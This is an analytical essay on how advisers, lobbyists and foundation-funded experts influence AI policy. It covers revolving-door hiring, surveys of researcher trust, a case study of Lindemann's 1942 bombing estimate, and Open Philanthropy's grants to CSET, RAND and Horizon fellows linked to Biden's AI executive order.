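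The rules also classify each person's employer, not their job. One person on the list leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government, which clearly involves dealing with officials, while another manages a child safety project at Meta, which may not. Some of the 98 may rarely speak to anyone in government, and others may have known nothing about AI when they were hired, so the list is not a count of brokers.

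In other ways the list is too narrow for that purpose. It leaves out people who moved from AI companies into government, and Trump officials who left for AI companies, such as Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI. It would probably also miss former officials who work on AI policy outside the industry. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026) describes one new group of this kind, the American Innovation Policy Forum. Its fellows plan to brief lawmakers, with advice from a council that includes former senior officials from the Obama and Biden administrations. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden.

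The list cannot show whether the AI industry hires an unusual share of former officials. The group searched for people who had joined AI companies and gives no total for those who went to banks, universities or law firms, so a hundred people could be a large or small share of the senior staff who left.

The group argues that the former officials who chose these jobs are helping AI companies "shore up their political power". It accepts that some had probably planned to stay in government but lost the chance when the Trump administration cut the civil service. A company might hire a former defence official for her influence, for her knowledge of security or because she was good at her job. The list shows that people changed employers but not that any of them gave slanted advice.

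### What officials and researchers say about trust

Researchers can ask about trust directly in surveys, but few have asked about trust in go-betweens. In the 2016 survey of congressional staff, few respondents were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise. This result shows a shortage but doesn't show whether distrust contributed to it. A staff member could be dissatisfied because she knows no experts, or because she knows several and trusts none of them.

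In another survey that Tran and colleagues describe, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. That may well be true, but officials who had mainly responded to pressure from a senator would also have had good reason to say so.

AI researchers surveyed in 2019 reported high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in national militaries. Researchers who distrust the military might also somewhat distrust an academic on secondment to a defence department, or they might still trust a former colleague who works there. The survey measured trust in institutions, so it doesn't show which is more common. It is also seven years old, and many researchers have since joined the companies they rated.

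A more recent survey can be used to compare researchers' views with what officials hear from the best-known researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a few powerful voices dominate public debate on AI and tend to stress extreme promises and threats. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

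An official who had met only advisers worried about extinction could easily misjudge what most AI researchers worry about, though the advisers could still be right about the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single worry, so the 3% would not include a researcher who thought extinction a serious possibility but fraud more pressing. Another 4%, whom they counted separately, named problems of keeping AI under human control. AI systems have become much more capable since the summer of 2024, and the answers might be different now.

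The response was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that rate matches the number who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4.3% of the number invited. Researchers with strong views on public debate, in either direction, may have been more likely to finish.

O'Donovan and colleagues mention an older idea from the sociology of technology, that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. They present it as a prediction and did not test it. Brokers are often one step removed, so if the prediction holds in AI, officials may hear a more confident account from a broker than from the engineer who tested the system, even when the broker has no stake in the outcome.

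Interviews and case studies might explain why an official believes a researcher. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) draws on two case studies of research on the social effects of technology to reject the common advice that researchers should simply translate their findings for policymakers. It argues that meaningful relationships are key to getting research into AI governance. This fits Supplee's report that meetings with researchers were associated with more use of research by legislators. Two cases can't show how often a relationship decides whether research gets used, and people who study successful cases may overlook the many friendly meetings that lead to nothing.

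If research reaches policy through relationships, researchers need much the same relationships with officials that lobbyists sell. Even after two years of helpful conversations, an official may not be able to tell whether she is dealing with a researcher or a lobbyist.

### Why influence is hard to infer

Officials usually choose their own advisers, so agreement between them may reflect that choice rather than the adviser's influence. Suppose an official who already wants to make safety tests compulsory appoints an adviser who shares her view. If the tests become compulsory a year later, the adviser may seem to have persuaded the government, though the official would have done the same without him. Tran and colleagues cite a similar warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself prove regulatory capture.

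It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook an adviser's influence. An adviser who persuades an official not to raise a subject may leave no trace, because there is no bill to compare with the advice.

Blanes i Vidal and colleagues avoided part of this problem because lobbyists do not decide when senators retire or lose elections. Researchers could look for similar breaks in AI policy, such as fellowships with end dates set in advance. But some fellows stay on as permanent staff, and offices probably keep the ones they find most useful. Comparing offices that kept their fellows with offices that lost them would make fellows look more valuable than they are. Even an unbiased comparison might measure only what happened to the broker. The lobbying studies estimate the monetary value of a connection to a senator, but they do not show that the senator voted differently because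 of it.

In their study of AI comments, Tran and colleagues included only dockets that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, because a response showed that the agency had seriously engaged with the evidence. If a company persuaded an agency to abandon a proposal before responding, the docket would not be in the data. The study could therefore miss the most successful lobbying on AI.

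## A historical case: Lindemann and the British bombing estimates

On 30 March 1942 the physicist Frederick Lindemann sent Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, a short calculation of what bombing could do to German cities. Churchill listened to Lindemann more than to any other scientist. The text survives, so we can compare it with what happened in the rest of the war. Most advice on AI is still too recent or too private to check in this way. Lobbying records, for example, show what clients pay for a connection but not what the lobbyist tells anyone.

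### How Lindemann gained Churchill's ear

In 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard to look for defences against air attack. The physicist Patrick Blackett was a member, and Lindemann soon joined. Lindemann championed devices such as air-to-air bombing, according to The Spectator (1961), and the others overruled him. Three members resigned in 1936, the air minister dissolved the committee, and two months later he re-formed it under Tizard without Lindemann, according to letters listed in *Catalogue of the papers of Frederick Alexander Lindemann* (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1981).

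When war began in 1939, Churchill took charge of the navy and asked his friend Lindemann to assemble a small group of economists. When Churchill became prime minister in May 1940, he kept the group as an independent office outside the normal structure of government. Its staff gathered figures from the departments and turned them into charts, and Lindemann then sent Churchill personal minutes, often with a recommendation or a draft for him to sign and send to the minister concerned. Churchill needed the help because his grasp of science was very shaky, according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*, and his mathematics had twice caused him to fail the army's entrance examination.

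Lindemann was not the only person with access to the data. Ministers challenged his figures when Churchill produced them in Cabinet, and Alton and Latham-Jackson mention bitter disputes, which eased after the departments appointed liaison officers. But by the time ministers responded to a calculation, Churchill had usually already read it and liked it.

Tizard lost regular access to the prime minister when Churchill came to power, but the Spectator's reviewer exaggerated in calling him "as ignominiously sacked as ever any man was". Tizard led a scientific mission to the United States that September, and in April 1942 he could still read Lindemann's calculation and answer it.

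### The minute of March 1942

The Royal Air Force's Bomber Command was in trouble that spring. In August 1941 a member of Lindemann's office had examined photographs taken on raids and found that fewer than a third of the aircraft that dropped their bombs had come within five miles of the target. The navy wanted long-range bombers to protect shipping, and members of Parliament were asking whether bombing Germany was worthwhile.

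Lindemann started from the German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns. He wrote that one ton of bombs on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber lasted nearly 14 missions and would carry about three tons on each. He rounded the total to 40 tons per bomber, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the great majority of the 22 million people there would lose their homes.

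Lindemann did not write out the last multiplication. At 40 tons each, 10,000 bombers would carry 400,000 tons. Half of that, at 100 to 200 people made homeless per ton, gives 20 to 40 million people, and the upper figure is nearly twice the towns' population of 22 million. The method assumes that every ton destroys intact houses, but many later bombs would fall on ruins. If bombs fall at random, the share of people made homeless is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the number who would be made homeless without any overlap, divided by 22 million. For Lindemann's range, this gives 60% to 84%, or about 13 to 18 million people. That is still an enormous number, so correcting this mistake alone would not have changed the argument much.

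His conclusion also depended on the claim that losing their homes would damage people's morale. He wrote that people seemed to mind this more than having friends or even relatives killed. He argued that Hull had shown signs of strain after raids that demolished only a tenth of its houses, and that Britain could do ten times as much harm to each of the German towns. He saw "little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people".

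The evidence about Hull came from a survey by the scientists J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, who had answered Lindemann's questions before their report appeared on 8 April. The report described anxiety in Hull and Birmingham, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on either town's health. The next day, Churchill circulated Lindemann's minute to the Defence Committee, the ministers and service chiefs who directed the war. Anyone who read the minute without the report would have thought that research supported the idea that bombing would break German morale, when the report gave reason to doubt it.

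### What Tizard and Blackett objected to

The air minister, Archibald Sinclair, and the head of the air force, Charles Portal, called the calculation "simple, clear and convincing". They also told Churchill that it would hold only if, among other things, enough bombers were built and crews could put half their bombs on target. Lindemann had stated the assumption about bombing accuracy himself.

Tizard thought most of the assumptions were too optimistic and worked through them again in a memorandum of 20 April. The table shows his figures beside Lindemann's, and the resulting totals.

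| | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Bombs carried | 400,000 tons | about 200,000 tons |
| Share falling on built-up areas | 50% | no more than 25% |
| Bombs on the 58 towns | 200,000 tons | no more than 50,000 tons |
| Damage compared with Hull | 10 times | 3 or 4 times |

The number of bombers was lower because factories usually delivered about 85% of what the government planned, and the navy's share had to come out of the total. Tizard also pointed out that if every bomber flew its 14 missions by the deadline, all of them would have been lost and the force would be no larger than when it started. He expected crews to have great difficulty finding towns at night, because better radar aids would not arrive until 1943.

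Tizard concluded that the bombing would be very damaging but not decisive by the middle of 1943, and that Britain might meanwhile lose the war in other ways, especially at sea. He told Sinclair that he did not disagree fundamentally with the bombing policy. The Spectator's *Boffins at War* (1965), a review of a biography of Tizard, likewise notes that he objected because of what the bombing would achieve for the effort involved, not on humanitarian grounds.

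Lindemann conceded little. He replied that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly "to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations", and that even three or four times the damage done to Hull would be catastrophic. Both men could be right, since bombing could be catastrophic for German cities without ending the war. But Churchill's decision about how many bombers to build depended on whether it would end the war. Tizard had sent his memorandum to Lindemann and to Sinclair, whose ministry wanted the bombers, so if either man passed it on to Churchill, it reached him through a supporter of the policy.

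Blackett independently put the overestimate at a factor of six. By then he headed operational research for the navy, which was competing with Bomber Command for aircraft. Tizard also favoured using more aircraft against enemy ships. The scientists' dispute therefore followed the one between the services, and each side had an institutional reason to prefer its own answer. These interests don't make Tizard's arithmetic wrong, and anyone with the production figures could check it.

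The government asked a judge, John Singleton, to assess what bombing would achieve in the next 6, 12 and 18 months. He reported on 20 May that bombing was unlikely to win the war alone but might be decisive if the Russians held out. He did not decide which of the competing estimates of damage to Britain was correct, so he had no baseline for measuring the damage to Germany. The head of the navy quoted the report to support his case, and Portal replied that it proved nothing.

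### Five, six and ten times too high

C. P. Snow, a novelist and former scientist, made the critics' factors famous. His 1960 Harvard lectures, published as *Science and Government*, turned the quarrel into a parable about how governments use scientists. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* quotes Snow as saying that Tizard found the estimate five times too high. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) reports Snow as saying that the post-war bombing survey found it ten times too high.

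Tizard's memorandum does not give a factor of five. His tonnage is a quarter of Lindemann's, and his comparison with Hull implies a factor of about three. He may have given the higher figure elsewhere. Wilkie also writes that Lindemann promised to destroy half the houses in every town of more than 50,000 people, and that he was in the Cabinet as paymaster general when he wrote the minute. The minute was about towns twice that size, and Lindemann did not become paymaster general until December 1942. Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* repeats the factors of five, six and ten together, although they come from different people and may not measure the same thing.

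The factor of ten is the hardest to interpret because the Crimson does not explain which of Lindemann's estimates the survey had checked. By the end of the war, bombing had made between five and seven and a half million Germans homeless, roughly a quarter to a third of the 22 million. A factor of ten might describe the damage by Lindemann's deadline of mid-1943, but it can't describe the final total. Neither comparison is a reliable test, because Britain never built or used the bombers quite as he assumed, and American bombers did part of the damage.

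The prediction about morale failed more clearly. Lindemann had thought that three or four times the damage to Hull, the level Tizard had cited, would be enough for catastrophic effects. That would have meant destroying or badly damaging 30% to 40% of dwellings. Bombing eventually did this to about 40% of the dwellings in Germany's largest cities, but Germany fought on until Allied armies occupied it. Correcting the number of bombers or their accuracy would not have exposed this mistake, and the critics' factors of five and six do not measure it.

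People still disagree about how much the bombing achieved. Tizard believed that Britain had used more manpower on it than Germany lost through the damage. But Torrey, who had worked on part of the American bombing survey, thought the survey's evidence supported quite different conclusions from those Blackett drew from it.

### Snow's warning about a scientific overlord

Snow concluded that it is dangerous to give one scientist the power Lindemann had, especially when the politicians around him cannot judge his advice. Secrecy made this worse. The arguments took place in closed meetings, where Snow said the majority didn't just defeat the minority view but "squashed" it. People called Tizard a defeatist, and he spent the rest of the war as president of an Oxford college.

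Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, called Snow's account "nonsense" in an attack summarised in The Harvard Crimson's *Radar Inventor Blasts Snow's Godkin Thesis On Tizard, Lindemann*. Snow had suggested that Britain might never have developed radar if Churchill had come to power earlier, because Lindemann opposed it. Watson-Watt replied that Lindemann had supported radar all along, and that Snow had arranged the facts as a novelist would. Watson-Watt had worked on radar at the time, so he was well placed to know, but he also had an interest in how his own role was remembered.

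Snow clearly sympathised with Tizard. Another early account came from Blackett, whose collection *Studies of War* (1962) includes a 1960 essay on Tizard and a 1961 essay called "Science and Government". Later readers therefore learned about the dispute largely from one of the losing scientists and an admirer of another. The text of the minute supports much of their criticism of it, but their portrait of Lindemann needs more caution.

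A more serious objection is that Lindemann did not decide the policy. On 14 February, six weeks before his minute, the Air Ministry had ordered Bomber Command to attack German cities. The air force had made a similar calculation in September 1941, estimating from the damage to British towns that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German ones. Churchill may have taken Lindemann's minute as independent support for that estimate, though both relied on the same kind of evidence. The Spectator's *Our Bombs on Random*, a review of the official history, calls attacks on whole cities at that time "the only alternative to no bombing at all".

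But the choice of targets did not settle how many aircraft Bomber Command would get. In February a senior minister had told Parliament that the policy was under review, and the Defence Committee never formally approved the February order. Lindemann's minute gave the air force a simple argument from a man Churchill trusted, when it might have lost squadrons to the navy. On 30 May a thousand bombers attacked Cologne and heavily damaged about a third of the city. The raid probably persuaded more people than either scientist's calculations did.

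Lindemann's defenders also deny that he kept other scientists away from Churchill. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, points out that Lindemann had brought Tizard, Bernal and Zuckerman to Churchill's attention. This rebuts the charge that he was the only scientist Churchill knew, but Snow's complaint was about whose advice Churchill followed.

### The radar committee

With Tizard's committee, by contrast, officers could question the scientists who did the work, and the scientists could find out for themselves what pilots needed. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 41* (2008), a speaker attributes the growing closeness between senior officers and government scientists mainly to the committee's creation. He took the point from a lecture by Blackett, who was not a neutral witness. Still, the committee helped bring about a chain of radar stations, and the control centres that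 used their reports, in time for the Battle of Britain in 1940.

Direct contact does not explain all of this. An officer could watch a test of whether a radar set detected an aircraft at a given distance, but nobody could test in advance whether a nation's morale would break. The committee also had several years of peace in which to work. It had reached harmony in 1936 partly by getting rid of Lindemann, so it was not a model of open disagreement.

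### What one wartime case can show

The 1942 minute shows that a trusted adviser can give a head of government a confident conclusion while the evidence against it circulates among other people, but it can't show how often this happens. Snow chose the story because it ended badly, and a history of Lindemann's successes would support a different lesson. Lindemann's office had exposed how inaccurate British bombing was, and he was right in an earlier dispute over the size of the German air force.

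In that dispute, British air intelligence put a German squadron's fighting strength at twelve aircraft, while Lindemann thought it was nine, with three in reserve. Singleton was again the judge, in December 1940. R. V. Jones, a physicist in air intelligence, directed him to the radio operators who recorded the call signs of individual German aircraft and had covered 80% to 90% of the long-range bombers. Singleton accepted a figure for German front-line strength a quarter lower than the old one. Lindemann and Singleton had the same roles in 1942, but Singleton then had only the rival estimates, whereas in 1940 he had a count that neither side had produced for the argument. Replacing Lindemann with Tizard would probably have given Churchill a better forecast in the spring of 1942, but still no such count to check it against.

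## Case reports: foundation-funded experts in Washington

American officials choose whom to listen to about AI, but one foundation has paid for many of the experts available to them. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported a university research centre, one of the country's best-known think tanks, and fellows who work in Congress and federal agencies. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

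### The grants and the ties to AI companies

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good through careful reasoning. Many of them fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) argued that the foundation's money was pushing policymakers' attention towards that possibility and away from harms AI already causes.

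The table combines grants reported in Politico's article with others from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a page on Open Philanthropy's website, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures is another of the couple's foundations.

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
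| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| RAND, for work on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for work on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |
| RAND, at its chief executive's discretion | $10.5 million | October 2023 |
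| Horizon Institute for Public Service, from Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| RAND, at its chief executive's discretion | $2.5 million | 2024 |

These grants come to about $140 million, without counting those to other think tanks, such as the Center for a New American Security.

Open Philanthropy also had close personal ties to Anthropic in 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance and recommended both discretionary gifts to RAND, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

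Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) says that he transferred the stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

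The transfer resolves the complaint that he stood to get richer, but a charity that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. That is still a conflict of interest, though a less common kind than a lobbyist's fee.

### Ben Buchanan at the White House

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow an expert from a university, a state or local government, or certain non-profits. The agency and the home institution agree on the job, the dates and how to divide the cost. An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more.

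Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held several senior posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022. Documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it at the end of each month.

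The government paid Buchanan's White House salary through reimbursement, although critics often describe these arrangements as private funding of public officials. Any pull he felt towards Open Philanthropy would have come from loyalty to colleagues or from the prospect of returning to CSET, which relied on the foundation for nearly all of its budget.

Conflict-of-interest law bars an official on a Personnel Act assignment from taking part in a matter that would directly affect the official's own finances or those of the home institution. Georgetown had no obvious financial stake in AI policy. The law doesn't cover the holdings of the home institution's donors, so Buchanan could follow every rule without resolving the critics' question.

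Buchanan helped design limits on exports of the most advanced computer chips to China. The Washington Examiner links this to Anthropic, which wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 urging it to keep the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and could well benefit from the controls. But a letter from 2025 is weak evidence about why officials adopted a policy years earlier, and people with no connection to Anthropic also wanted the controls, including many who worried mainly about China's military.

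Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The article concedes that his ties to CSET don't mean the centre or its donors dictated his views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Such donors can still affect how often officials hear those people's advice, even if they may not change the advice itself.

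The arrangement had a precedent. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarised reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies, so that case involved both private money for officials' pay and a donor with a direct stake in the industry, a combination that the documents on Buchanan do not show.

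### RAND and the executive order

Matheny became chief executive of RAND after he left the White House. In 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest, and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, sent a plan to require developers of advanced AI to obtain licences to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday explained that the proposal was not yet final.

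A draft can be private for ordinary reasons, but the 40 staff had received a policy proposal from an expert at a respected institution, and researchers who disagreed with it had no published text to respond to.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Earlier that month, Matheny had told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Eleven months after the signing, Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND seemed to have had an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He cited a Politico report, published after the signing, that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, which dealt with safety. A RAND spokesperson had described RAND's contribution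 as initial recommendations for some provisions.

RAND took part in both accounts, which makes this a firmer case of influence than most, but the accounts differ on how much it contributed. Cruz wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony in September 2023. The order contained 150 requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers*, so RAND could have got everything it asked for without having anything to do with most of the text, though the six could have been among the most important. The match doesn't by itself show that RAND persuaded the White House, which might have already decided on the policy and asked RAND to help write it.

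Cruz's letter also calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though the foundation's money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. It says Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million to advance work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That phrase is the foundation's name for an area of its grantmaking, and RAND used part of the money for its graduate school and a research centre on China. The letter describes Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, but Anthropic says he left in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

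Hiday said that RAND's guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Such guidelines can stop a donor from editing a report. They are less effective when the chief executive may spend a gift as he chooses, because the donor can support an agenda by choosing which chief executive to fund. Open Philanthropy said openly that it made its 2024 gift partly because Matheny's earlier work had impressed it.

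### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Section 4 of the order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful AI models, including the results of safety tests. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is

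operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and parts of words in its training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

Neither Cruz's letter nor the Washington Examiner's articles identify who proposed this number. In the letter, Cruz attributes much of section 4 to RAND but never mentions the threshold. This evidence is not enough to credit or blame RAND for the number.

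The order itself qualified the 10^26-operation threshold in two ways. The threshold applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it was required to update regularly. The order also defined the models of concern partly by what they could do, such as making it much easier for a non-expert to design a biological weapon. The amount of computation was a convenient stand-in for that ability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

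Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, which the governor signed that September, uses the same number. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of a frontier model includes no test of dangerous ability. The law addresses the reservation about keeping the number current, but more weakly than the order did. A state agency must recommend updates to the definition every year, whereas the order let the Commerce Department make changes itself.

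This can happen without any deception. Legislators need a threshold that companies can apply, and 10^26 is much easier to write into a bill than a judgement about what a model might enable. But smaller models can become dangerous as training methods improve, and a large one may be harmless. An official who hears only the number could easily mistake it for a scientific finding about where the danger begins.

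Critics of the order could also leave out details. Cruz's letter says that the order let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". The next sentence narrows this to "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for the powerful systems it targeted, but does not mention the threshold that exempted most companies from reporting.

### RAND's study of biological attacks

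RAND's work on biological weapons allows a better test of accuracy because the preliminary and final results are both public. On 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest published an interim report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The language models they tested did not give explicit instructions for making a biological weapon, but did offer guidance that could help someone plan an attack. They said they did not yet know whether this guidance went beyond what people could already find online.

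For the final report, published in January 2024, RAND compared teams playing attackers, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts scored how workable each team's plan was, and the two groups' scores showed no statistically significant difference. The study had so few teams that it could have missed a modest effect, and it tested only 2023 models. In later trials, OpenAI found at most a small benefit in early 2024, while Anthropic found a much larger one in 2025 for people who planned with Claude Opus 4.

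The people who drafted the order could have read the interim report but not the final result. Some senators had formed a view before either was published. When Alstott and others testified in September 2023 about existential risks from AI, especially biological ones, Senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A warning can be reasonable before anyone has done the experiment, especially when the possible harm is so large. But someone would have needed to go back to Romney in January and tell him the result.

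The study also counts in RAND's favour. Open Philanthropy, whose concern about catastrophic risk was publicly known, had given RAND $10 million for work on biosecurity in May 2023. Eight months later RAND published a result that made the models of the day look less dangerous. One would not expect that result if the foundation had controlled RAND's findings. The study is weaker evidence about how RAND chose its research questions, which a funder's priorities are more likely to influence.

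### Horizon's fellows

Buchanan and Matheny were senior and already had government experience or academic standing. Horizon's fellows are mostly earlier in their careers, and many have never worked in policy. Open Philanthropy started the fellowship with a call for applications in 2021, offering training, help finding a post, and full funding for six to twelve months, with the chance of a second term.

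The foundation said openly that it regarded the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology as one of its top priorities, expected American policy to shape them, and wanted to help people interested in the subject try policy work. Fellows in Congress would educate members, prepare hearings and draft legislation. The foundation planned to pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner organisation.

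By October 2023, the three senators leading AI work for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI developers. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, and also found fellows at the conservative Heritage Foundation.

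Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, helped launch CSET and worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that CSET had found it risky to hire engineers with no policy experience, and often found it easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He thought this wasted good technical talent. He also said that he ran the fellowship independently even while Open Philanthropy was incubating it, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use fellows to influence particular policies.

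Levine likewise told Politico that the foundation played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. The 2021 call for applications suggests that this separation was less visible at the start. It was written entirely in Open Philanthropy's name, and fellowships could be renewed only with the foundation's agreement. Zwetsloot's team worked as consultants to the foundation, so the wording may reflect the legal arrangement rather than who made the decisions, but applicants could hardly have known that.

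Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen fellowship applicants for their views on long-term risk. Politico found a document, last updated in August 2022, which said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk and think that others exaggerate it. Still, an advertisement like this probably attracts more worried applicants than unworried ones, even if the programme rejects nobody for their views.

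A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views on effective altruism and export controls vary widely. The source may be biased, but some fellows have also published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Advisers who trained together could still share a technical mistake about what AI might do, even if they disagree on policy and belong to different parties. The wider circle is also small. Matheny founded CSET, hired Buchanan from it and sat on Horizon's advisory board, and Horizon has placed fellows at CSET and RAND.

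### Should a funder's concerns disqualify a fellow?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He said they also should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their funder could gain. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

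The description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than it fits Horizon as a whole, since Horizon is not an AI company and its fellows have varied backgrounds. Zwetsloot said that in his experience some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies. Stretton's rule would still be clear and easy to enforce. But a foundation with no interest in AI policy is unlikely to pay for AI experts in Congress, so a strict version would leave most privately funded fellows with nothing relevant to do.

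David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure instead. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation, at arm's length from the pro-Israel lobby, that paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Disclosure has its own weaknesses, as the coin-jar experiments showed, but officials can't try to allow for a funder's possible influence on a fellow unless they know who pays the fellow's salary.

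Tax filings give only part of that information. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and then recommends where it should go. The filing names the charity but need not name the donor. The stated purpose of the $7.5 million grant is "health". Horizon has other named supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but these records don't show how much Horizon still depends on Moskovitz and Tuna.

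The critics also worry about two kinds of interest, the first of which is financial. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that the experts in this network could help bring in licensing, which only a few companies could afford. Levine replied that rules for the largest models would burden rich companies and exempt smaller ones. Both effects are possible, depending on where the rules set the size threshold and how fast smaller companies reach it.

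The companies also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to license developers, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". If the network was promoting licensing to benefit Anthropic, it was promoting a policy that one of the company's founders had publicly rejected.

The other interest is ideological, and the evidence for it is better because the foundation stated its priorities itself. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He and Raji feared that Congress would spend its limited attention on speculative disasters instead of bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Hiday answered that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. That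 is true, but a senator's office with one AI fellow may have time for only one bill.

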